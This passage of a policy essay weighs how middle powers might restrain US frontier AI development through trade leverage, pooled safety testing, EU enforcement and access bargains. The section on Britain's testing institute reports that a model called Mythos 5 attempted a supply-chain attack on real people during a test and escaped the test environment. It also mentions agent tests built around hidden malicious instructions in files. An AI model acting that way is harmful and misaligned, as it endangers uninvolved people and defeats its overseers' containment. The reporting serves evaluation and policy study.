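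The proposal also depends on acting early. While superintelligence looks distant, *B*, the gain that a powerful state expects from continuing, is modest, and the loss of trade might outweigh it. If the state's leaders come to believe that permanent dominance is a few years away, *B* becomes so large that they might accept almost any economic loss, and Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that even complete isolation might then fail. But governments are unlikely to accept the burdens of such a treaty until the danger looks close, so they will be hardest to persuade when the pressure would work best. Chip supplies would also provide leverage for only a limited time, since the companion paper forecasts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within a handful of years.

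Brookings objects to any use of mutual dependence as a threat. It expects the United States to push back even against a cooperative middle-power effort, perhaps by attaching licence conditions to advanced chips or using security ties to discourage members. It also describes a draft letter from the US State Department to countries taking part in American AI initiatives. The letter says that signing Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI supply chains, is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters, which reported on the draft in August, could not establish whether the department would send it. Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed Pax Silica, so they would have to consider this possible objection before forming a separate supply-chain coalition.

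Brookings would rather make the dependence visible so that each side has a reason for restraint. This would be safer than an open threat, but it is closer to one than Brookings suggests, because American officials have a reason to hold back only if they believe Europe or Japan might withhold something. The former officials Dylan interviewed had not believed that the Dutch might do so.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

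The EU already has a law for collective economic retaliation, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*, the immediate impetus was China's informal trade retaliation against Lithuania in 2021 over Lithuania's ties with Taiwan.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as the use or threat of a trade or investment measure to make the EU or a member state do, stop or change something. The EU can respond with tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, or limits on services, investment and intellectual property rights. The export restrictions could cover chipmaking machines. But the response must be proportionate to the injury, and it comes at the end of a long procedure:

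| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Declare that it is coercion | Council of member governments, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 |
| Seek a settlement and assess whether to respond | Commission | Normally up to 6 months |
| Approve the response | Commission, with the backing of a committee of member states | No fixed limit |
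| Wait before applying it | Commission | Normally up to 3 months |

If every step with a time limit took the full time allowed, the procedure would take about fifteen months. The Commission can move faster, and in justified cases it can skip the final warning to the other country. But a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries with 65 percent of the EU's population, has to agree twice, first to declare that coercion has taken place and later to approve the response in committee.

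The June order would probably have fallen outside this law because it made no demand on any European government. The cut-off also ended long before an ordinary examination would have.

The Greenland dispute was a much better fit for the EU's anti-coercion instrument. On 17 January 2026, President Trump announced a tariff on eight European countries, six of them EU members. It would start at 10 percent on 1 February, rise to 25 percent in June, and stay in place until they reached a deal for the United States to buy Greenland. Fortune (2026) reported that President Macron wanted the EU to use the instrument for the first time.

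At an emergency meeting the next day, the member states chose to try diplomacy first (Euronews, *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution*, 2026). Three days later, the Associated Press (2026) reported that most of the 27 governments were still sceptical about using the trade "bazooka". The same day, *EU Parliament to ask Commission to deploy trade bazooka* (Gijs and Griera, 2026) reported that the European Parliament's trade committee was preparing to ask the Commission to begin an examination. Trump then dropped the tariff threat, before the EU had formally begun the procedure.

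The possibility of retaliation may have helped. The EU also had tariffs ready on about €93 billion of American goods, which it could have imposed much more quickly. But American share prices had just fallen sharply, and Trump said he had reached the outline of an agreement on Greenland with NATO's secretary general. The German research institute SWP (2026) had argued that the instrument might alter American calculations despite its slow procedure. It is unclear whether it did, because the pressure ended quickly and for several possible reasons.

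*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), lists 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU countries since 2016. The broadest case directly affected seven countries, and twelve member states do not appear in the list. To reach the 15 votes needed for the Council to find that coercion has taken place, the victims therefore always need help from countries that have suffered little and may hesitate because joining in could attract retaliation. GTPO proposes that the Commission make this finding instead, while governments keep control over the response.

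The EU does not appear to have used the instrument since January. In November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (*Europe needs new trade tools*, 2026) still described the main obstacle as political and asked whether member states could ever agree to use it.

### China's rare-earth controls

China had shown the year before how much faster a single government can act. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of metals, for uses that include the powerful magnets in cars, weapons and factory equipment. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and makes most of the magnets.

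Manufacturers soon ran short of rare earths. Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week in May, and some European suppliers stopped production lines. The United States responded with restrictions of its own, including one on chip-design software. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports and the United States lifted the software restriction. Lutnick said publicly that the United States had imposed measures because the rare earths were not arriving, and would lift those measures as supplies resumed.

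On 9 October China went further and announced that many foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This rule was much like the American one on foreign products. Exports used to make advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods.

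This is much clearer evidence of constraint than the Greenland affair. The United States withdrew measures it had wanted to keep, and its officials linked some of the concessions to rare-earth supplies. China still had this leverage in October 2026, when it was able to offer the EU more predictable rare-earth licences as part of a trade settlement, according to GTPO. The drawback for China was that using the chokepoint gave the United States a stronger reason to pay for its own mines and magnet factories, but these take years to build.

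The Chinese order came from a single government, while the EU needed at least 15 to agree. That explains much of the difference in speed, but the Dutch case shows that being able to act alone is not enough. The Netherlands could have stopped ASML's exports on its own, but the Americans did not expect it to, because it could not have withstood their response. China's economy was large enough to absorb heavy tariffs, and it did not rely on the United States for its defence.

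A coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea would be closer to China in economic size than the Netherlands is, but it would still depend on American protection. It would also need a way to reach decisions before pressure on individual members took effect. Agreeing on penalties in advance might speed up those decisions, but each government would still have to impose them.

China also asked for much less than Amadori and colleagues want. It obtained relief from particular tariffs and export restrictions, which the United States could grant without giving up anything it regarded as vital. A coalition might have a reasonable chance of winning similar concessions, such as the return of a withdrawn model or a licence for AI chips. The rare-earth case is weak evidence that a coalition could make either power abandon superintelligence.

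## The case for pooled safety testing and oversight

Members of a testing pool have to do much less than members of an embargo. They find out what an AI system can do, tell people, and rely on someone with more power to act on it. This work depends more on skilled staff than on chips, so supporters think middle powers could do it about as well as the United States. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, presented his country as an honest broker at the United Nations in September and proposed a leading role for its AI Security Institute, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

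Testers can also gain influence when developers and regulators elsewhere use their tests, because the people who write a test help decide what counts as dangerous. A government with a large market can go further and refuse entry to products that fail. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that middle powers acting alone can build the machinery needed for treaties that bind frontier developers, but can't write those treaties.

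### From access to consequence

For a test to restrain anyone, five things have to happen in order:

| Link | What has to happen | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Testers get to use the model, preferably before its release | The developer, or the government of the developer's country |
| Test | Testers measure what they meant to measure | Nobody needs to, since poor methods are enough |
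| Finding | Testers reach a conclusion that others trust | Any member of a pool that works by consensus |
| Publication | The result reaches people who can use it | The developer, by contract, or a government, on security grounds |
| Consequence | Someone with power acts on it | The powerful state, by ignoring the result or punishing whoever acts |

If each of the five links held with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵). Pooling staff and methods mainly improves the test and the finding. Even if it made both certain, the chain would hold only about half the time (0.8³). In practice the links are not independent, because a government that wants to hide something can refuse access, classify the result and ignore whatever leaks.

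### Britain's record as a tester

Britain's institute, which began in 2023 with £100 million, shows what good testers can achieve. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's restricted model, and published its assessment within days of the company's announcement. It runs models through "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model tries to carry out a complete attack. One range has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six attempts out of ten, compared with three for the version tested first, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's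 GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend, so outsiders could use a measure that neither company had designed to judge how much the models had improved.

The institute has also published findings that reflect badly on an American model. In July, during one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The episode also reflected badly on the institute, whose test setup had let a model reach the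 outside world. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute counted nineteen unsanctioned actions of this kind in ten test runs.

Disclosures like these, many of them by the developers themselves, have had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would work more with outside evaluators. In September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that promised independent audits or evaluations, though it gave no sign of regulation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). However, the companies chose what to promise and can decide how to keep those promises.

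The science behind safety tests is also limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that researchers can infer little from test results about behaviour outside the settings in which they obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that accuracy falls as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents acting on their own. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore usually find a respectable reason to doubt it.

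Contracts can also stop publication. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking developers to give evaluators full editorial control and never to make payment depend on the findings. A public institute funded by its government doesn't rely on developers for payment, but it still has to agree terms with them whenever access is voluntary.

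### The network of institutes

Ten members pool some of this work in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

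Its members have run three joint testing exercises. In the first, a pilot, they tested the same model on two testing platforms to see how the method affected the results, according to Singapore AISI. In the second, they examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)).

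In the third exercise, members tested AI agents, which plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led one half, in which two models faced about 160 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in English and eight other languages. Some requests were openly harmful, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators checked their judgments (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026)). Britain led the other half, on cyberattacks, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025)).

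Seah and colleagues write that the purpose of these exercises was to improve methods, and that results and capabilities were not the main focus. The exercises were never meant to put pressure on anyone. The paper calls the models in the fraud and privacy tests A, B, C and D, so no developer had to defend a bad score. The network published its first guide to best practice only in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul (AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Shared methods make it harder to dismiss a later finding as one country's opinion, but someone still has to run the tests that produce it.

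The United States belongs to the network but does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise. Its testing body has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It works with the company Scale AI on tests such as DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale has already tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. If developers can satisfy the US government with American tests, the network's guide will matter mainly to countries that don't host a frontier developer.

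Those countries have mostly given their testers no power. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, 22 percent are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body lacks the authority to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty requires model developers to undergo or carry out evaluations.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can give a test legal consequences. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, order corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory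 Powers*. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.5 billion.

In 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, who also handle industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Reports from company employees could partly make up for missing access, because the Office would know what to ask for.

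The only enforcement reported so far is requests for information. In late August the Office asked some of the leading developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It asked more than 30 other companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler, who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their official title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Mätzler also writes that the Office now expects firms to have their paperwork ready.

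It is uncertain whether the Commission would go as far as a large fine under the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. She also quotes a European business association that described Europe's response to the first reported autonomous AI intrusion, in July, as silence. Leicht thinks the AI Office's demands will add little to what developers must already disclose under SB 53, a 2025 California law. He also argues that pressure from Brussels makes it harder for Americans to push for regulation, because opponents can call their proposals European.

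Even successful enforcement might change only what happens in Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for its European customers at little cost. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so following the code could change the product for everyone. The second view seems right for training and built-in safeguards, and the first for most of the reporting.

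The law probably doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps out of Europe. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and a government could use a model for military or intelligence purposes without selling it. The Office therefore has less authority over the restricted systems that other governments worry about most than over products on general sale.

### A declaration, a proposed board and a research fund

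On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results in a standard format. They also promise to warn each other of serious incidents, Global News reported.

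The repository would help institutes publish their findings, which each now has to negotiate alone. But the promise covers only "non-sensitive" findings, and a finding that could restrain a powerful state is likely to be sensitive. The declaration is also voluntary, and the list of signatories published that day did not include the United States, Britain, China, Google or Meta. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

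Canada wants a more permanent institution. In September, Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. OpenAI has endorsed the idea. On 3 December, Solomon said the board was urgently needed but would not say whether it would definitely be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

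The financial board has no power to enforce its recommendations. It has had influence largely because the United States helped to found it after the 2008 crash and put many of its standards into American rules. Solomon told BetaKit that the new board might be created through the G7 or the G20, both of which include the United States. But President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Other countries could start without him, but their board would then see only those American models that developers were willing and allowed to submit.

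Canada's AI Safety Institute received C$50 million in the national AI strategy, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), and a further C$2 million in December for research on cyber defence. Canada will contribute up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million to LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to develop safer AI, for staff, computers and an office in Germany, according to Mondaq (2026). Together they are offering up to six times the institute's C$50 million. LawZero is trying to build a system that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. Bengio hopes it could judge whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. If it worked, it would give testers a tool that no foreign developer could take back, but it would not give them access to other developers' models.

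### Who got to test Mythos

Access to Mythos during 2026 shows how much foreign testers depend on the United States. In April, while the British institute was already testing Mythos Preview, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe about the model. Only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*). In May, Anthropic was still refusing EU regulators access. Three Japanese banks, meanwhile, reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister (Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*).

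The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of negotiation that the June cut-off had interrupted. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

Britain lost its privileged position at the same time. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that Britain's safety testing institute did not get to test before release. The White House later asked to test new models first. An American official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, ITPro reported. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it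 still had early access to some of the most capable models (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of AI models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

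Nobody has explained publicly why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1, so it isn't clear whether the developer or the US government made that decision. Either could have withheld it, because British access rests on voluntary agreements. The institute's expertise did help. It tested Mythos months before any EU agency, and it was working on new models again within weeks of the American request. Expertise seems to help testers get access when the US government doesn't object, but it doesn't enable them to overcome an objection.

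A pool could spread the benefit by sharing one member's results with the rest. In April, German and French officials could have learned a good deal from a full British report. But sharing might make access harder to get, because American officials who worry about what Britain might see would worry more if nine other governments would see it too.

### The December findings on cryptography

In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

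The US National Security Agency issued a public warning on 2 December. Britain supported it the next day, and Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of its National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, and concerned algorithms in current use (CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). The Record reported that week that Britain could say this because the United States had briefed it. A government without such a briefing had to trust the Americans or look for the weaknesses itself.

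The companies had good reason to keep the method secret, because publishing it would have helped attackers before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. An international body might well have kept it secret too. But for a time, two companies and one government knew about weaknesses in every other country's security that those countries did not know about, and no testing network had a right to be told. The EU's law would probably not have helped either, because the models were unreleased. The case gives some support to joint development of frontier models, because two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third capable developer might have found them too.

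### Inspectors in Iraq

Weapons inspectors in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 had far better conditions than any AI institute has today, but their findings did not stop a powerful state, the United States, from invading. In November 2002, as the United States threatened to invade over Iraq's suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to give inspectors immediate access to any site in the country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear weapons work, while a UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months.

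On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix was less definite, because Iraq had not accounted for some of its old chemical and biological weapons, and he wanted months more to resolve the open questions. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

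On the nuclear question, four of the five links held. The inspectors had access, tested thoroughly, reached the right answer and announced it publicly. They also constrained Iraq, which began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles after Blix's experts found that the missiles exceeded the UN's range limit. But Iraq was a weak state facing more than 200,000 American and British troops, who were also the main reason it had let the inspectors in. The inspectors had no comparable force to use against the United States.

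The United States had already shown that it could remove the head of an inspection agency. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty it enforces. Membership would have meant inspections by his staff, and Bustani believed this was why the United States wanted him out before it made its case for war. American officials accused him of mismanagement. The United States paid about a fifth of the organisation's budget and threatened to withhold the money, which gave other members a strong reason to go along. In April 2002 they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, although they had unanimously reappointed him two years earlier. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in July 2003, after the war had begun.

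Defenders of inspection reply that preventing the war is too high a standard. The United States, Britain and Spain abandoned a second resolution authorising force on 17 March because France was threatening a veto and they could not find the nine votes needed. ElBaradei's and Blix's reports gave undecided members such as Chile and Mexico a public reason to withhold their support. The lack of UN approval made the war more expensive for the United States. Other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the UN had authorised. In 2003 the United States paid for nearly all of its own campaign.

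This reply is partly right. France and Germany had their own reasons for opposing the war, so the inspectors were only partly responsible for the missing votes, but they did increase the penalty for going to war. In the earlier notation, the expected penalty *pL* was above zero, but *B*, the gain that the Bush administration expected from the war, was larger. A government less committed to its plan might have stopped. The memory of Iraq helped to restrain a later government. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against joining American strikes on Syria, and Prime Minister David Cameron told it that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. President Obama then asked Congress for approval and did not strike, though a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons was probably the more important reason.

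## The case against an outside counterweight: bargaining for access, or including the powerful state

France and the weapons inspectors made the Iraq war more expensive for the United States but did not stop it. This fits the argument of *World Out of Balance*, a 2008 book by the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth. They examined four things that scholars thought constrained the United States: international institutions, economic interdependence, the need for legitimacy, and *balancing*, in which other countries arm or ally against the strongest one. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, they concluded that the international environment does not tightly constrain American security policy.

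Many theorists expect a stronger leading state to provoke more balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth predicted that balancing would stop working once the leading state's advantage passed a certain threshold, which Stuenkel's *Book review* (2015) calls a bold prediction. A coalition that can match a very strong state needs many members, each of which would rather let the others contribute, and the strong state can punish the first to join. If each member has a 90 percent chance of holding firm under pressure, and the coalition fails if anyone leaves, a coalition of three survives about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), but a coalition of twelve only about 28 percent (0.9¹²).

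Having enough combined resources does not guarantee an effective counterweight. *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue about the book of the same name, points out that the European Union, China and other powers together had enough economic strength to balance the United States in 2003. After the fall of Baghdad, the European opponents of the Iraq War managed only a small meeting that critics mocked as the "chocolate summit".

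The theory fits AI less well, because a company like ASML gives a small country more weight than its economy would suggest and because the United States has a serious rival. A 2023 reply to Brooks and Wohlforth from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, argues that China's efforts to counter American power show that the United States is no longer unrivalled. This rivalry helps only a middle power that is willing to play the two countries against each other.

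People who doubt that outsiders can restrain a powerful state think only its own consent could bind it, so they would either bargain for a share of what it builds or include it in the institution.

### Bargaining for a share

Leicht writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," and he doesn't expect a Democratic administration to bring it back. He thinks most people with real power over AI have never heard of the campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations. Worse, he thinks campaigners who announced that they would use foreign laws and treaties to restrain the United States have made such treaties harder to get. He wants middle powers to prepare for the misuse of AI and look after their own economies, which might one day make them strong enough to influence AI development again.

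In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht also warns against retreating into self-sufficiency. He describes how a country that makes its businesses use second-rate domestic AI would have to protect them from foreign competitors with better tools, and then protect their customers too. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than everyone else. Leicht doesn't expect ageing European economies to do the same.

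Middle powers therefore need American models. Leicht argued in *Cut Off*, a month before the June order, that these models would become scarce. Developers fear misuse and *distillation*, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on their model's outputs. They are also short of chips. Another copy of an office program costs its maker almost nothing, but every request to a frontier model uses computing power that could have served someone else, so developers have less to gain from a large foreign market than makers of ordinary software do. Leicht also expected the US government to use its control over access to win unrelated disputes.

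Leicht's remedy is *compute for access*. A middle power offers an American developer a site, cheap electricity and fast permits for a data centre. In return, the developer promises in writing to sell its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He told 80,000 Hours that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months, and that a country able to deliver a gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) in one to two years could probably get such a promise.

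Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with Washington, which might cancel an agreement over an unrelated issue. A company that broke its promise of access would be left with an expensive building and no electricity. If the US government ordered a cut-off, the developer and its chip supplier would have reason to lobby for an exception to protect their foreign contracts. That pressure would come from inside American politics, where Leicht thinks it can still work. The promise would cover only models on general sale. For access to restricted models such as Mythos, he expects that host countries would have to meet American security standards and limit their ties to China.

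Leicht knew of no existing deal with such a guarantee. He thinks the United Arab Emirates could not ask for one, because it had enough trouble getting permission to import the chips. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from Chatham House, describes the same case more favourably. It says the Emirates chose from a position of strength to "align" with one superpower, trading technological independence for infrastructure and privileged access to American AI. The paper advises countries on this path to put the terms in writing, bargain hard when they join, and keep enough engineers of their own to be able to leave. It also warns that a country that aligns is betting that the superpower will remain willing to share.

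Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought wants a stronger guarantee. He also thinks middle powers should host data centres, and he advises them against building frontier models. He wants them to use American AI so widely that developers would lose a great deal by cutting them off, invest heavily in the developers, and support American foreign policy. But he thinks they also need an alternative, and he sees only China as one. If the United States refused them its best models and China offered its own, he thinks they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead.

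Davidson thinks that access might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If developers kept a fifth of the gains and 70 percent of the rest arose abroad, foreigners would receive 56 percent of the total (0.8 × 0.7). He admits that this is the hopeful case, and that the United States might instead become so dominant that it no longer needs anyone's help. He therefore suggests that allies demand "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdraws access, and that they also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help crush other countries. He concedes that Americans might think the second demand insane, since the refusal would bind them only if they could never retrain the system or switch it off.

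The threat to turn to China is hard to combine with the rest of his plan. A country that had adopted American AI throughout its economy and supported American diplomacy would find it very hard to switch. Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for protection against China and its ally North Korea. And China's draft export controls suggest that it might ration its best models too.

Paul Röttger made a simpler case in a statement published by the Science Media Center and reported by The Decoder. He argued that Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Those threats would use the same markets and chokepoints as the plans for joint pressure, but for a much smaller purpose. The US government might well believe that Europe would retaliate over a broken contract,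 since retaliating would cost Europe far less than an embargo meant to end superintelligence research. If the threat worked, it would constrain the United States, but only in its decisions about access.

### When the supplier's government refuses

The June order is the obvious objection to bargaining for access, because it cut off close allies along with everyone else. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that it was a "red herring" because nobody, including Americans, had access to Fable 5. Britain was therefore no worse off than the United States, and the order would not have broken a contract promising equal treatment. He also argued that the government would rarely have serious security reasons to cut off only foreigners, since a model that is safe enough to sell to any American company can't be very dangerous.

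The reply is weak. The order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access too only because, as Brookings notes, Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. If it could have, Americans would have kept Fable 5 while the British and Japanese lost it for security reasons, which is the case Leicht thought unlikely. Reed recorded his interview with Leicht on 19 June. Later that month, the government restored American institutions' access to Mythos 5 while the allies were still waiting.

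Leicht can fairly answer that nobody had yet tried his strategy, since no country had a data-centre contract with an access guarantee. But Anthropic already had strong commercial reasons to oppose the order and was meeting officials almost daily. More foreign contracts would have given it a stronger argument and perhaps more allies in the industry, but they would not have let it disobey the order. A contract with a company is only as reliable as the government that regulates it, and Chatham House calls the administration's approach to controlling these models "volatile".

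Britain lost access to American atomic secrets in 1946, although it had contributed research and scientists to the wartime bomb project. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1944 that the collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, but Congress, most of whose members knew nothing of the agreement, passed a law against sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958. By then Britain had something to offer, and withholding secrets could no longer stop it from getting the weapon. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also made the United States more eager to cooperate. The episode supports the case for building a joint model, although no middle power can afford to build frontier AI alone, as Britain did with its bomb.

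### Why a leading state might tie its own hands

If a powerful state can always overrule its companies' promises, the state would have to bind itself. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry explained why it might want to. A country that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone, itself included. Domination requires constant enforcement because weaker states resist. By building institutions, the leader gives up some freedom now, but the others cooperate more willingly, and the arrangement may still favour the leader after its power has declined.

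The weaker states gain some protection against being dominated or abandoned. By this logic, a wider gap in power gives both sides more reason to agree, since the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. Ikenberry thought democracies could make such bargains more credibly because their allies can see how they reach decisions and can lobby the people who make them. His main example is the United States, which built institutions with the other industrial democracies after 1945. Ikenberry (2019) revisited the argument in *Reflections on After victory* in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China.

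Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted its central idea of "binding institutions". Randall Stone made a more specific criticism in his 2011 book *Controlling Institutions*. He argued that international organisations have two sets of rules, formal and informal. In ordinary times they follow the formal rules, which often give weaker members more say than their power would justify. When the leading state thinks something vital is at stake, it uses informal means, such as its contacts with senior staff, to get its way. The other members accept this because they would rather have an organisation that sometimes gives way to the leading state than one without it.

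Stone's best evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, too few to approve a loan alone. But Stone found that countries important to American foreign policy received easier terms when the US government intervened.

If Stone is right, a joint AI institution would constrain the United States on routine matters but give way on important ones. American officials already treat frontier AI as vital to national security, so besides votes, the other members would need leverage over the United States that still worked when it wanted to break the rules.

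### Three designs for shared control

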